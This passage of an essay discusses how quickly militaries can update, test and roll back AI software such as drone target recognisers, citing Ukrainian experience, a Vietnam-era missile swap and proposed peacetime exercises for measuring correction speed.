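Installing the new version brings other delays. Steckler reports that making AI software work on Ukrainian drones takes hours of engineering because the drones vary so much, from factory models to handmade and 3D-printed ones. Users can also be reluctant to install an update. During the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship captain delayed an AI-based update, unsure about using it in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training. The captain may also have been right to prefer a system whose faults the crew already knew.

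The reported cycles in Ukraine are short by peacetime standards. According to Patt's testimony, countermeasures appear about two weeks after a new weapon does, and a radio needs reprogramming or replacement after about three months. Steckler reports that Ukraine took one or two years to test and approve uncrewed systems before 2022, and has since cut that to as little as two weeks. The full repair cycle also includes finding the fault and collecting data.

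Keeping programmers close to the front seems to help. Patt reports that Ukrainian units able to change their own drone software reach about 50 percent efficiency, while those that depend on companies struggle to reach 20 percent. He does not define efficiency, and units with their own programmers may also have better pilots and more money. But a programmer who can talk to the pilot the day a fault appears should find its cause more easily.

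### Repairs that add new faults

An update can make a system worse because the same parameters handle many kinds of input. Training that raises a recogniser's scores for vehicles under netting may also change its scores for vehicles in the open or for farm sheds. Steckler describes driverless cars that, after researchers trained them on crash data, swerved so aggressively to avoid accidents that they had more of them.

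Suppose an update raises accuracy on netted vehicles from 40 to 80 percent but lowers it on all others from 95 to 90 percent. If a share c of the enemy's vehicles are under netting, the overall change in percentage points is

40c − 5(1 − c),

which is positive only if c is above about 11 percent. Developers who test only on pictures of netting will see a large improvement and miss the loss. The update may help on one part of the front, where netting is common, and do harm on another.

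The Air Force had a similar experience over Vietnam. It replaced the Sidewinder on its F-4D fighters with the Falcon missile, which could engage targets over a wider range of positions. But the Falcon carried so little coolant that pilots had to fire it within two minutes of arming it. It performed poorly, and in less than three months the Air Force decided to go back to the Sidewinder. It then had to rewire the aircraft, which it had equipped to carry only the Falcon.

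Developers can reduce these risks by testing every update on the old tasks as well as the new one, but this takes time. By the same rule, to show that an update mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 ambulances for military trucks, they need to test it on about 3,000 varied pictures of ambulances and find no errors. If the current version fails against half of the enemy's vehicles, a commander may not want to wait while developers collect those pictures.

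How long the commander should wait depends on how much harm a bad update could do. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That is reasonable for a cheap drone whose pilot still chooses the target, but not for an air-defence system that could shoot down an airliner on its first day. For many systems, a sensible compromise is to give the update to a tenth of the units and keep the old version on every device. This limits the damage from a new fault, but units still running the old version remain vulnerable to whatever the enemy was already doing, and rare faults may not show up in a tenth of the force.

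### Measuring the speed of correction in peacetime

A force can measure how quickly it detects and repairs faults by planting some in its own systems, although it cannot rehearse the actual surprise. In an exercise, testers could secretly alter the recogniser in some units so that it misses trucks with a certain marking, and leave it unchanged in others. They would record how long each unit took to report a problem and then to find the cause. The units with the unchanged recogniser would show how often people report faults that do not exist. Staff who expect a planted fault in every exercise will look for one, so testers should plant them rarely and without warning.

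A rollback, a return to an earlier version of the software, is easier to time. The force could order every unit to restore the last approved version and count the hours until 95 percent of devices had restored it and passed a short check that they still worked with other systems. It should run some of these drills with communications jammed. The average time may be misleading if a few ships at sea take weeks.

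The most realistic test is probably to let the opposing side change its behaviour halfway through an exercise. It might use new decoys, jam a frequency it had left alone or attack from an unexpected direction. The US Air Force applied part of this idea in 1975, when it started an exercise called Red Flag. Research had found that most combat losses came in a pilot's first ten missions, and Red Flag was meant to give pilots the experience of those missions in advance. To measure how well a force corrects its methods, organisers would also need to record its performance every day before and after the opposing side's change.

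Suppose two units hit 80 percent of their targets before the change. One drops to 60 percent and takes 20 days to recover, while the other drops to 30 percent and recovers in 5. If both stay at the lower level until they recover, the total shortfall is

20 × 20 = 400 and 50 × 5 = 250

percentage-point days. The second unit does better over the whole period, as Howard's argument would suggest. But after three days its shortfall is 150 and the first unit's only 60, and it does not pull ahead until halfway through the thirteenth day. A force that expects a long war should prefer the unit that corrects itself quickly, and one that fears a war of a few days should prefer the unit that the surprise hurts less.

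Applying these times to a war would still require a transfer assumption. The enemy may bomb the office that retrains the model, and the people who label pictures may be dead or exhausted. But the British artillery changed much faster under fire than it had in peace. An exercise can at least expose delays that war is unlikely to remove, such as an update that only one contractor can install or an aircraft that can't carry the old missile.
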